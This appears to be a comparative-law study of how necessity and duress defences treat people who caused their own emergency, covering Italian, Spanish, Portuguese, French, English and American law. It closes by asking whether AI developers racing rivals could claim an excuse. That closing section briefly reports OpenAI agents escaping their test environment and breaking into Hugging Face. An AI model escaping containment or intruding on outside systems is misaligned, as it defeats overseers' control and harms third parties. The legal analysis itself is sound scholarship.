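The trial court in Trapani acquitted both men in 2019. It found that they had committed the acts, but in self-defence under article 52. International law forbids sending a person to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, a principle known as non-refoulement. The court held that this principle gave the migrants a right, that the order to return them violated that right, and that their reaction was proportionate. It also found that they had not voluntarily caused the danger.

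That last finding was necessary even though article 52, unlike article 54, does not mention self-caused danger. Italian courts have read the condition that the danger not be self-caused into the requirement that the defence be necessary. They developed it for brawls, challenges and duels, where both sides want to fight and neither can claim it needed to defend itself.

In June 2020 the Palermo court of appeal relied on this condition to convict the men. It sentenced each of them to three and a half years in prison and a €52,000 fine, and refused them the general mitigation. Masera (2020), in *I migranti che si oppongono al rimpatrio in Libia non possono invocare*, quotes the central passages. The court reasoned that the migrants had planned an extremely dangerous crossing and then called for help. Together with the smugglers, they had "artificially" created an emergency so that someone would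 rescue them and take them to Europe. The court therefore saw the protest as the last step of a criminal plan that was about to fail.

The judges also worried that an acquittal would encourage crime, because anyone could then set out from Libya in an unseaworthy boat, be picked up by an Italian ship and threaten the crew without being punished. They called the trial court's approach "in some way criminogenic".

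Masera objected that migrants in Libya had often been held in detention centres and tortured, so it was wrong to describe their departure as voluntary and to equate them with the smugglers. More importantly, Masera argued, the court of appeal had considered the danger of shipwreck when the relevant danger was being returned to Libya. Boarding an unsafe boat may expose a person to shipwreck, but it does not cause a captain to take them back to Libya after the shipwreck has been averted.

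The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, agreed. In December 2021 it quashed the convictions without ordering a new trial (Maccanico, *Italian Court of Cassation*, 2022). The full reasons followed in April 2022 (English translation in Canestrini Lex, *Opposing deportation to Lybia is not a crime*, 2022). The court accepted that self-defence requires a danger the person did not voluntarily cause. But there was no evidence that the two men had organised the voyage or colluded with the smugglers. The court of appeal had introduced that idea itself, although the prosecution had not alleged it.

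The Court of Cassation added that even if the men had been the smugglers' accomplices, the danger of shipwreck was over by the time of the protest. The only relevant danger was the return to Libya, and the court of appeal had not explained why the men had caused that danger too. The judges rejected the idea of a "serial voluntary causation of danger", in which, once a person has caused one danger, every later danger also counts as self-caused. Libya was not a safe place in July 2018, the return was unlawful, and the only way to avoid it without resisting was to jump overboard and drown. Nobody had argued that the men's reaction was disproportionate.

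None of the three courts decided the case under article 54, the necessity provision. The court of appeal criticised the trial judge for treating the flight from Libya as an act of necessity and then the protest as self-defence, so that the first defence supported the second. Sabella (2020), in *Il caso Vos Thalassa*, calls this a carousel of defences. Masera thinks there was no such chain, because the two men were not on trial for making the crossing. In his account, rescuers are the ones who normally need article 54 in such cases, because prosecutors might otherwise accuse them of bringing migrants into Italy illegally. The smugglers who engineered the emergency remain punishable.

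The court's method should still apply to article 54, since the clause on voluntary causation refers to the danger that the person is trying to escape. A judge has to identify that danger before asking who caused it. Identifying the danger first would be useful in any country, and it would have exposed the flaw in the Palermo judgment.

The court of appeal could still have argued that people leaving Libya in 2018 knew that its coast guard might send them back, so the second danger was a foreseeable result of the crossing. The best answer is that the return was somebody else's unlawful act, and people do not have to accept a wrong merely because they could foresee it. The German court that refused to blame a wife for staying with a violent husband seems to have thought the same. Separating the two dangers would also be artificial where the second follows naturally from the first, as with hypothermia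 after a shipwreck.

*La Libia non è un "Paese sicuro"* (Serrao, 2024) reports that in 2024 the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction of a ship's captain who had handed migrants over to a Libyan patrol boat.

### Spain

Spain's rule is the most lenient towards carelessness. Article 20(5) of the Spanish code exempts a person who, in a state of necessity, harms someone else's legal interest or breaches a duty in order to avoid a harm to themselves or another. The exemption applies only if the harm done is not greater than the harm avoided, the person did not intentionally provoke the situation of necessity, and their job or office does not oblige them to sacrifice themselves.

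The article does not limit the kind of harm, so harm to property can count. The prevailing view is that the defence justifies an act that prevents a greater harm but only excuses one that prevents an equal harm, as when one castaway drowns another to survive. Other scholars treat both as justified. Article 20(6) separately exempts people who act from insuperable fear and does not mention provocation.

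The word "intentionally" clearly excludes negligence, so the careless sailor keeps the defence. Spanish lawyers disagree about what the person must have intended. Suppose a shopkeeper sets fire to his own shop to collect the insurance. The fire spreads faster than he expected, and he knocks down a customer on the stairs as he escapes. He intended the danger (the fire) but not the conflict (having to injure someone to survive).

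He loses the full defence if provoking the danger is enough, but keeps it if he must have provoked the conflict. The wording favours the second, narrower reading, because the article refers to a "situation of necessity", and a fire in an empty building is not yet one. A broader reading would also extend criminal liability beyond the text. But on the narrow reading, the requirement applies to hardly anyone except a person who stages an emergency as a pretext, such as a skipper who deliberately brings one life jacket for two people. That reading also treats the arsonist like somebody whose house was struck by lightning, which seems wrong.

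Some Spanish scholars avoid this result by judging the earlier conduct separately. Necessity may cover the injury on the stairs, but the shopkeeper can still be guilty of negligently injuring the customer by starting a fire in a building where people might be present. Under the same approach, the sailor would be acquitted of intentional killing but could be convicted of negligent killing for setting out without a life jacket. This describes what he did wrong more accurately than the German conviction for an intentional offence, but it requires showing that his earlier carelessness was itself enough for a negligent offence.

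People who intentionally provoked the emergency can still receive a lower penalty. Under articles 21(1) and 68, someone who meets only some of the requirements of a defence has an incomplete defence, and the court must lower the penalty by one or two degrees. The ordinary range for intentional killing is ten to fifteen years in prison. One degree lower is five years to just under ten, and two degrees lower is two and a half years to just under five. The court chooses between one and two degrees according to how many requirements are missing and how important they are. Even an incomplete defence requires a real emergency.

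### Portugal

Portugal, like Germany, has separate articles for justification and excuse, but it puts the clause on self-caused danger in the article on justification (Article 34), while Germany puts it in the one on excuse. Article 34 allows an act that averts a present danger to any legally protected interest. The interest saved must be appreciably superior to the one sacrificed, and it must be reasonable to impose the sacrifice on the victim. The person must also not have voluntarily created the danger, "except where it is a matter of protecting the interest of a third party".

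Article 35, on the excuse, has no such clause. It excuses a person who acts against a danger to their own or someone else's life, physical integrity, honour or freedom, if it was not reasonable to demand different conduct in the circumstances. If the danger is to other interests, such as property, the court may reduce the penalty or, in exceptional cases, impose none.

The German arrangement is sensible if the concern is blame. The Portuguese one makes sense from the victim's point of view, because it is a lot to ask a cabin owner to tolerate a break-in by someone who created the emergency on purpose. An excuse doesn't require the owner to tolerate the break-in, so the law can be more flexible about granting one.

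The exception for third parties follows from the same concern. If a man deliberately sets fire to a barn and then finds a child inside, he may smash a neighbour's gate to fetch water. The child did nothing to create the danger, and the neighbour would have had to accept the same damage from any other rescuer.

The exception does not help the father in the boat, because he saved one life by sacrificing another and article 34 does not cover that. His defence would have to come from article 35, under which the court would ask whether it was reasonable to require him to let his daughter drown. The court could consider his carelessness, but no rule would require it to hold that carelessness against him.

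The word "voluntarily" creates the same uncertainty as in Italy. The exception favors a narrow reading, because it shows that the drafters were thinking about who should bear the consequences of a choice, and a careless person has not chosen the danger. On that reading, negligence does not exclude the justification, but it can still affect whether it is reasonable to impose the sacrifice on the victim.

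### France

Under Article 122-7 of the French Penal Code, someone who does what is necessary to protect themselves, another person or property from a present or imminent danger is not criminally responsible, unless the means are disproportionate to the threat. Bossan's online law course, *Droit pénal général*, classes the defence as a justification, based on the objective situation and not on the person's state of mind. Even so, French courts appear to let an uninvolved victim claim compensation. They refuse the defence to political activists, such as people who destroy genetically modified maize to prevent it from spreading.

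The article does not mention prior fault. The condition comes from cases that are older than the present code, which took effect in 1994.

The French courts first had to create the defence, because the code of 1810 had no general rule on necessity. *緊急避難の基本構造に関する一考察（２・完）* (寺嶋 2021), a Japanese study of French necessity, traces how they did so. In 1898 a court in Château-Thierry acquitted a woman named Ménard, who had stolen a loaf of bread after she and her mother had gone without food for thirty-six hours. The judge relied on the effect of hunger on her free will, and the court of appeal relied on her lack of criminal intent. Neither treated necessity as a separate defence, but the idea that she was blameless for her situation already appeared in the judge's regret that a mother could lack bread "through no fault of her own".

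In January 1954, a court in Saint-Nazaire, France, held that defendants could not rely on necessity if their own fault had caused the emergency. A lorry driver had followed another lorry towards a level crossing. The keeper lowered the barrier on the far side and signalled to him to stop, but he drove onto the tracks even though he had time to stop. With a train approaching and no time to reverse, he accelerated and smashed through the barriers ahead. Nobody could have blamed him for that last decision alone, but the court convicted him of damaging the barriers because his own carelessness had put him in the emergency. The court of appeal in Rennes agreed.

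The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, first expressly recognised necessity in the Lesage case of 25 June 1958. A man was driving at 80 kilometres an hour with his wife and child beside him when the front passenger door flew open for no known reason. They were about to fall out, so he reached for them with his right hand and steered left with the other to avoid running them over. His car blocked the road and collided with one coming the other way. The couple in that car and a passenger in his own were badly hurt.

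The court of appeal in Rennes acquitted him of negligently causing the injuries. The Court of Cassation set the acquittal aside and sent the case to Angers because the judges in Rennes had left three questions open: whether a less dangerous manoeuvre would have saved his wife and child, how the danger to the two of them compared with the danger to everyone else, and whether he had created the emergency himself by seating them next to a door that might open on its own or if one of them touched it by mistake.

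Although Lesage was trying to save his family, the court still asked whether he was at fault. This is stricter than the prevailing German view of the careless father, and the reverse of the Portuguese exception. Requiring that he not be at fault may have made little difference in this case, though, because Lesage was charged with negligence, and putting his family beside an unreliable door could itself have been negligent.

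The condition still applies under the new code. In 2010 the Court of Cassation applied it to a hunter who had shot Cannelle, a protected bear, in the Pyrenees. He had joined a hunt in an area where people had reported the bear and her cubs, and he came face to face with her. The court held that he could not plead necessity because his own earlier fault had put him in danger.

Bossan reports that many scholars object to the Lesage rule because article 122-7 contains no such restriction and because judges are supposed to assess necessity at the moment of the offence. The first objection is more serious, since a judge who adds a condition to a defence widens the criminal law. Supporters can reply that lawmakers knew the rule when they wrote the article and would have rejected it openly if they had disagreed. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, but the court has not changed its position.

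France has a separate excuse of irresistible constraint, which applies when someone had no freedom to act differently, but the courts restrict it in the same way. In the Trémintin case of 1921, a sailor missed his ship because the police had locked him up for drunkenness. The Court of Cassation rejected his arrest as a defence to desertion because he had brought it on himself.

France has no partial defence of necessity either. But judges there have so much freedom in sentencing that a conviction can have mild consequences. Even for a killing punishable by a fixed term, the minimum sentence is one year.

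### From the strictest rule to the most lenient

The table ranks the rules by how little fault is enough to defeat the defence. Negligence is enough in both Italy and France, and Italy comes first because its courts have less room to reduce the sentence. Germany is included for comparison, using the breach-of-duty reading of its rule. Portugal has two rows because its two articles treat prior fault differently.

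The order would change for someone who was merely careless. They are safest in Spain, where only intention counts, while a Swiss or Portuguese court may hold carelessness against them when deciding what it could reasonably expect of them. The last column shows this for the sailor who forgets his life jacket and takes his companion's.

| Rule | Earlier conduct that defeats the defence | What remains | The forgetful sailor |
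|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, article 54 | Causing the danger voluntarily, which courts extend to negligence | General mitigation, up to a third | Loses the defence |
| France, article 122-7 | Any fault that led to the danger, under case law | Wide sentencing discretion | Loses the defence |
| Germany, section 35 | Breach of duty, if the court can also expect the person to accept the danger | Optional reduction | Probably loses the defence |
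| Austria, section 10 | Knowingly entering the danger without a recognised reason | Mitigation at sentencing | Keeps the defence |
| Portugal, article 34 (justification) | Voluntarily creating the danger, except to protect someone else | Possible excuse under article 35 | Not covered, because the lives are equal |
| Spain, article 20(5) | Intentionally provoking the situation | Compulsory reduction by one or two degrees | Keeps the defence, but may be guilty of negligent killing |
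| Portugal, article 35 (excuse) | None named; the court decides what was reasonable | Mitigation at sentencing | Depends on the court |
| Switzerland, article 18 | None named; the court decides what was reasonable | Compulsory reduction | Acquittal or a reduced sentence |

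## How common-law duress treats people who exposed themselves to pressure

England has no comprehensive criminal code, so judges developed its rule on people who bring an emergency on themselves, mainly in cases of duress. Duress is a defence for someone who commits an offence because of a threat of death or serious injury. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it. If it fails to, the defendant is acquitted.

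### Threats in English law

The Court of Appeal's *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016) sets out the two central questions in duress: whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed that refusing would lead to death or serious injury and, if so, whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would also have given in. The second question resembles the German test of reasonable expectation, but it depends on how much pressure an ordinary person could withstand rather than on what the law can fairly demand.

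The threat may be against the defendant, his immediate family or someone for whose safety he reasonably feels responsible. Threats to property don't count. The Court of Appeal has said, provisionally, that a threat to lock someone up would not be enough by itself, whereas section 35 of the German code protects liberty as well as life and limb.

Duress is no defence to murder in England. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) that this applies to accomplices as well as to the killer. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors, also rules out the defence for attempted murder and for treason involving the death of the sovereign. A father who kills a stranger because kidnappers will otherwise kill his son cannot rely on duress, even if he did nothing to expose himself to the threat.

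A defendant must also have had no chance to escape the threat. If he did not expect the violence to follow "immediately or almost immediately", a jury will usually conclude that he could have gone to the police. The German court that upheld the cannabis grower's conviction reasoned similarly.

### Hasan and the company a person keeps

The leading case on prior fault is the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and bodyguard for Claire Taeger, who owned an escort agency. According to Hasan, Taeger then became involved with a man named Sullivan, who had a reputation as a violent drug dealer and boasted of three murders. Hasan said that in January 2000, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home, and Sullivan threatened him and his family with harm unless he stole the contents of a safe. The second man said he had a gun, drove Hasan to the house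 and handed him a knife. Hasan broke in but could not open the safe.

The trial judge told the jurors to reject the defence if Hasan had voluntarily put himself where he "knew he was likely to be subjected to threats". They convicted him, and he received nine years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it and made the rule stricter than the one the jury had heard. Lord Bingham, for the majority, held that a person loses the defence if he voluntarily "becomes or remains" associated with criminals when he knows, or ought to know, that they may subject him to compulsion.

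Two features of this rule matter for the comparison with Germany. It is objective, so a defendant can lose the defence because of a risk he should have noticed but did not. He can also lose it if he should have foreseen compulsion of any kind, not only compulsion to commit a crime.

The second point had been in dispute. In 1999 the Court of Appeal required foresight of pressure to commit offences of the kind charged, a decision later overruled in *Hasan*. But other judges had already moved away from it in cases about drug debts. In *Regina v Heath*, also from 1999, a man who owed money to his supplier collected a consignment of drugs under threat. The court held that "awareness of the risk of compulsion" was what mattered. In *Regina v Harmer*, two years later, the defendant argued that he had not foreseen that his supplier might make him commit crimes, but the court held that his lack of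 foresight did not help him.

Hefendehl's reading of section 35 would have helped Harmer, because a person who exposed himself to pressure would lose the excuse only if he had foreseen the need to harm someone else's interests. The English judges were less concerned with what such a person deserves, and Lord Bingham's stated reason was that the law must discourage people from associating with known criminals. He chose the objective test for the same reason, but thought it would matter little in practice, since jurors would rarely believe that a man who joined criminals had missed an obvious risk.

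That is probably true of gang members, but the Brandford case shows that it is less clear for people whose connection to crime is a relationship. Olivia Brandford was 18 when police stopped her boyfriend's car in Portsmouth in August 2014 and found that she was carrying 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin inside her body. She said he had told her the night before that violent men were forcing him to deal, and that his life depended on not losing the drugs. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress because Brandford had heard of the threats only from her boyfriend.

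The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning, because a threat can be real even if a messenger delivers it, but it upheld the conviction. Nobody had threatened immediate violence, and she had been free to go out alone that evening to buy latex gloves. The court also relied on voluntary association. In the previous eight months, attackers had pepper-sprayed and stabbed her boyfriend, and a friend of his had been murdered. She knew about these events and his earlier drug conviction, but had stayed with him.

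This is hard to square with the German decision that a wife had not caused the danger from her violent husband merely by staying. The cases differ, because Brandford's boyfriend was a convicted dealer and the people she feared were his associates. But the English rule expressly covers people who *remain* in bad company. The New Law Journal's *Criminal Law* (2008) reports that the court in R v Ali stressed the foreseeable risk of violent compulsion rather than what the threatener was engaged in. Read literally, that could also deny the defence to a woman whose partner beats her and later forces her to steal. A court could avoid this by holding that she had not stayed voluntarily. Baroness Hale raised the position of such women in Hasan, and according to a 2013 article in Family Law, judges narrowed duress to deal with gangs and left battered women with very little protection.

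Parliament has since given some of these defendants another defence. Under section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which the Court of Appeal reproduces in *Charlotte Finch v R* (2026), an adult is not guilty if slavery or trafficking-related exploitation compelled the act and a reasonable person in the same situation would have had no realistic alternative. The section has no clause on voluntary association, but it excludes a long list of offences.

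### Dangers that nobody threatens

English law also recognises duress of circumstances, which extends the defence beyond human threats. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the Court of Appeal accepted this defence in a 1989 reckless driving case, in which the driver might have had to drive as he did to avoid death or serious injury. Courts ask the same two questions as in cases of threats, but about the danger posed by the situation rather than by a person.

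English courts have refused to excuse murder by necessity since 1884, when two shipwrecked sailors stood trial for killing and eating a cabin boy. The sailor who tears off his companion's life jacket is therefore guilty of murder if he knew that his companion would almost certainly drown, and so is the ferry passenger who did nothing to cause her own danger. The question of why the law should treat the two differently troubles German scholars but doesn't arise in English law.

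Canada has come closest to the German idea of an excuse. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984) concerned a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. The ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and had the cargo taken ashore, where police seized it. The smugglers pleaded necessity when prosecutors charged them with importing the drug into Canada.

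In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Dickson described necessity as an excuse for people who realistically had no choice. The act remains wrong, but punishing it would be unjust. He did not think the defendants lost the defence simply because they were smuggling. It mattered more whether they should have foreseen that their conduct would probably lead to an emergency that required them to break the law. This test is close to Hefendehl's condition, and more generous than the Austrian practice of presuming that people engaged in crime entered the emergency without a recognised reason. The court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly directed the jury on whether the crew had a lawful alternative.

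The Canadian defence still differs from section 35. *Necessity and Death*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, points out that Canadian judges classify necessity as an excuse but also require proportionality, which belongs more naturally to a justification. The article supports keeping intentional killings outside the defence.

### Recklessness and negligence in the Model Penal Code

In the United States, the most carefully drafted rule is in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. By 1983, the code had influenced new criminal codes in thirty-four states.

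Section 2.09 gives a defence to someone coerced by another person's use or threat of unlawful force, if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". It is wider than English duress because the force need not threaten death or serious injury, the person in danger can be a stranger, and the section doesn't exclude murder.

The rule on prior fault has two parts:

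- A person who "recklessly placed himself in a situation in which it was probable" that he would come under duress loses the defence to every offence.
- A person who was only negligent in doing so loses it for offences that require no more than negligence.

Under the code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. In each case the conduct must be a "gross deviation" from the relevant standard, so ordinary carelessness is not enough even for negligence.

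Suppose a bookkeeper takes a job with a firm that any sensible person would have recognised as a front for armed robbers. The robbers later force her at gunpoint to drive through a crowd, and a pedestrian dies. Under the American rule, if she was negligent in taking the job and coercion was probable, she still has a defence to murder but can be guilty of negligent homicide. This is better than the German approach because the conviction matches her earlier fault. German law has only a full excuse or a conviction for the intentional offence, so it has to correct the result through the sentence.

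But the grading stops at recklessness, which removes the defence for every offence. If the bookkeeper ignored warning signs she had noticed, she loses the defence even to murder, although she never wanted anyone to die. The code's explanatory note accepts that a person who was merely reckless can be liable for an offence with a higher mental requirement. The code's separate lesser-evil justification is more consistent, because someone who recklessly created the emergency loses it only for offences where recklessness is enough for guilt. But *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that this justification requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm the offence is meant to prevent, so it can't help someone who kills one person to save one.

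Natural dangers fall under that justification too, since section 2.09 covers only unlawful force. *Excuse*, an encyclopedia entry on the American defence, compares two drivers who must run over a drunk lying on the road or die. An escaping prisoner is threatening to kill the first driver, and the second will go over a precipice if he swerves. Only the first can plead duress. The drafters reasoned that in the first case the law can still punish whoever made the threat, but that matters little to the second driver. Section 35 treats both drivers alike.

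States differ in how closely they follow the model. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* copies its rule on prior fault almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Duress* omits the negligence clause, so only people who intentionally or recklessly expose themselves to pressure lose the defence. In New Jersey, duress can only reduce murder to manslaughter, according to jury directions from the New Jersey Courts. The *Maine Revised Statutes* rule out the defence for anyone who killed intentionally or knowingly.

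### Five points of comparison

| | Germany, section 35 | English duress | Model Penal Code, section 2.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | People or nature | Threats, with a parallel defence for circumstances | Unlawful force by a person |
| Offences covered | All, including intentional killing | All except murder, attempted murder and some treason | All, though some states restrict it for murder |
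| Prior fault that counts | Causing the danger, usually read as a breach of duty | Associating with criminals when compulsion was foreseeable | Recklessness, or negligence for offences that require no more |
| If the defence fails | Conviction, with an optional reduction on a statutory scale | Conviction, with ordinary mitigation | Conviction, with ordinary mitigation |
| Discretion over prior fault | The court must still decide whether it could expect the person to accept the danger | None once the conditions for exclusion are met | None once the conditions for exclusion are met |

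The last row shows the clearest difference in method. A German court can still excuse a defendant who caused the danger, because causing it is only one reason to expect him to bear it. An English jury must reject the defence if it finds voluntary association and foreseeable compulsion, however terrible the threat and however minor the crime. English jurors use judgement in deciding what was foreseeable, and American jurors have even more room in deciding whether conduct was a gross deviation, but neither can then decide whether losing the defence would be fair.

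Common-law judges can make up for some of this at sentencing. The Court of Appeal cut Brandford's term from 28 months to 21, partly because her boyfriend had duped or pressured her, even though the pressure fell "well short of duress". Under the Model Penal Code, judges must also give weight to substantial grounds for an excuse that fail to establish a defence. For most crimes, the German reduction therefore has a rough equivalent, although English judges have no fixed scale to apply.

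Murder is the exception in England, because it carries a mandatory life sentence. The judge can shorten the minimum term the prisoner must serve before becoming eligible for release, but can't replace the life sentence. A German court that refuses the excuse to someone who caused the danger can reduce a life sentence to as little as three years.

### The debtor who carries drugs

A man borrows money from a lender. He knows the lender has debtors beaten up if they don't pay, but he has not heard of the lender making anyone commit crimes. A year later he can't repay the loan. The lender arrives with two men and tells him to take a parcel of heroin to another town at once, or they will break his legs. He takes it, and they follow him all the way. We assume that he has no chance to reach the police and that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in.

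Under section 35 he is in much the same position as the borrower whose violent lenders ordered him to beat up a stranger. Taking the loan was probably a breach of duty, so the case depends on what he should have foreseen. If it is enough that he should have foreseen violence, he caused the danger. On Hefendehl's view he did not cause it, because he had no reason to expect that he would have to commit an offence to escape the violence. Even on the stricter reading, the court must consider whether it could expect him to accept broken legs rather than carry one parcel. If it refuses the excuse, it may still reduce his sentence.

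Under Hasan, the borrower loses the defence because he voluntarily dealt with a man who used criminal violence and should have foreseen that this man might use it to compel him. It makes no difference that he expected demands for money and was instead given a parcel of heroin. His lawyer could argue that taking one loan is not an "association" and that, unlike the defendants in Heath and Harmer, he had not dealt with drug suppliers, but that argument looks weak after Ali.

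Mitigation would then matter a good deal. The Court of Appeal's *BMJ v R* (2025) concerns a man whom police caught in 2015 with 22.5 grams of heroin and about £1,800 in cash. He pleaded guilty and said he was supplying drugs to pay off a dealer, after men with baseball bats had come to his mother's house. The sentencing judge accepted that he had been under pressure and lowered the starting point from four and a half years to three and a half. Credit for his plea and other mitigation reduced the final sentence to two and a half years. The appeal judges rejected his claim that he had been a trafficking victim, but found that the sentence had taken proper account of the pressure.

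The debtor's best chance of keeping the defence is under the Model Penal Code. He knowingly ran a risk of violence, but section 2.09 removes the defence only if it was *probable* that he would be coerced into committing an offence, and on these facts it was not. Even if he had been negligent about that risk, he would keep the defence, because drug trafficking offences normally require knowledge, not just negligence.

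The results change with what he knew when he took the loan:

| What he knew | Section 35 | Hasan | Section 2.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender regularly made debtors carry drugs | Caused the danger, and probably loses the excuse | Loses the defence | Loses the defence if coercion was probable |
| The lender was violent | Depends on what he had to foresee | Loses the defence | Probably keeps it |
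| Nothing, though he should have realised that the lender was violent | Depends on what he had to foresee | Probably loses the defence | Keeps it |

The results in the second row differ because the tests differ on what the defendant had to foresee. Hasan requires only foreseeable compulsion, while section 2.09 and Hefendehl's reading require the prospect of having to do wrong. The third row also shows the effect of the objective test. English law treats a man who should have known nearly the same as one who did know, but the Model Penal Code treats the man who should have known much more leniently.

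In England, the defence would fail for a different reason if the lender demanded only his money and the debtor decided to earn it by carrying drugs for someone else. The Crown Prosecution Service cites the 1994 case of Cole, who robbed building societies after a loan shark threatened him and his girlfriend. Cole could not plead duress because the lender had not told him to commit a crime. Section 2.09 would probably lead to the same result, since it applies only if the threat coerced the person into the conduct charged. Section 35 has no such condition, and the danger to the debtor's legs is the same whatever the lender demands. But the debtor would have to show that carrying drugs was the least harmful way to avert that danger, which is much harder when nobody has ordered him to do it.

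## Whether competition between AI developers is a danger the excuse covers

The debtor who carries heroin to save his legs at least faces a danger that section 35 covers. It is less clear that an AI developer under pressure from its rivals does. If it doesn't, it has no excuse under section 35, whether or not it helped to start the race.

No court appears to have ruled on such a plea, in Germany or elsewhere. Building powerful AI is mostly legal, and people need an excuse only for a wrong. A German case would probably begin with a death. Prosecutors could charge the people who released the system with negligent killing, or with intentional killing if they had seen the death as possible and accepted it. Until such a case arises, section 35 is mainly useful as an analogy for moral judgment. If it is wrong to build a system that one believes has a real chance of killing many people, the conditions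 of section 35 can help us judge whether a developer who does so should be excused.

### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has set out the argument in most detail. Its first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore recommends strict measures for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

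When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also complained that governments had acted slowly, and warned that the strictest safeguards might be impossible "without collective action". Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), is more cautious. In *An Alien Mind*, he considers the need for defences against other AI to be the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against making it "an excuse for recklessness". He also writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

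The strongest version of the race excuse is that a careful developer would not end the race by stopping. The danger would remain, in the hands of less careful developers, and the people who would have made the leading systems safer could no longer do so. On this view, the developer has no safe choice, so nobody can fairly blame it for continuing.

Most of this is an argument that continuing development is right. A developer that continues because it expects the world to be less safe if it stops is offering a justification, which in German law belongs under section 34. The excuse is a fallback for a developer that was wrong to continue but could not fairly have been expected to do otherwise. None of the statements above amounts to a claim of excuse, because none includes an admission of wrongdoing.

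### Three dangers in one word

The danger from competition can be that a developer loses customers and influence, that a hostile state gains power, or that a less careful rival builds an AI that kills people. Section 35 treats these dangers differently.

| Condition | Lost market or influence | Hostile state gains power | Careless rival's AI kills people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | No | Only if it threatens life, limb or freedom of movement | Yes |
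| Danger to the developer's staff or people close to them | No, only to the business | Possible | Yes, if it threatens everyone |
| Present danger | Sometimes | Doubtful | Disputed |
| No other means | Rarely | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Intent to rescue | No | Possible | Possible |

### Losing the market

Commercial loss does not meet the first condition. A company that falls behind loses revenue, staff and influence over how AI develops, but section 35 protects only life, limb and liberty. If the developer argues that its influence saves lives, the interest at stake is other people's lives, and the developer has to show that a rival endangers those lives.

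Under Swiss law, a developer's assets could count at the first step because article 18 also protects property, but the other conditions still apply. A rival's better model usually takes months to hurt a business, which leaves time to cut costs, find a partner or sell something else. Even a developer facing sudden ruin would probably get at most a lower sentence, since a court would expect it to lose money rather than endanger lives.

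### A hostile state

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he writes in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Section 35 does not cover much of what people fear from authoritarian rule, because "liberty" there means physical freedom to move about. Censorship, surveillance and the end of free elections do not count, but war and mass imprisonment do. The danger would count even if millions of others faced it too, as long as it also threatened the developer's staff or their families.

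The danger must also be present. A developer could argue that it must act now because a lead in AI takes years to build, and it would be too late to start once a hostile army had the technology. But the developer would still need evidence that an attack or mass arrests were likely, not just a general fear of what another state might do with powerful AI.

Governments also have better means of dealing with foreign powers than a private company does. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic than a pause. In the slowdown he describes, democracies would constrain China through security and export measures, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. If such a slowdown is realistic, building dangerous AI faster is not the only way to avert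 the danger.

### A careless rival

A rival's AI that might kill people threatens life, the interest that section 35 protects most clearly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). A danger to everyone includes the developer's own children, so the limit to relatives and close persons is less of an obstacle here. If the rival's AI threatened only strangers, the developer would need the unwritten excuse.

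It is harder to say whether the danger is present. The courts' definition of a present danger sets no percentage, and a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is enormous. But most of that risk comes from systems nobody has built yet. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". A developer would struggle to plead that a danger is present if it had written in its own policy that the danger was still to come.

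The evidence has since become stronger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its development. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". One could compare this to the lasting danger from the violent husband, but the comparison helps OpenAI less than other developers because the agents were its own.

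A more serious difficulty is that the excuse requires the wrongful act to be able to avert the danger. The castaway who pushes another man off the plank saves himself from drowning, but a developer that builds a dangerous AI does not stop its rival from building one. The developer adds a second source of the same danger to the same people, including its own staff.

To call this a rescue, the developer has to explain how its own progress makes the rival's AI less harmful. The developer might build defences, as Pachocki suggests, or develop safety methods that rivals copy. There is some evidence that rivals do copy, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. But Anthropic has since given up the commitment to pause that its first policy contained.

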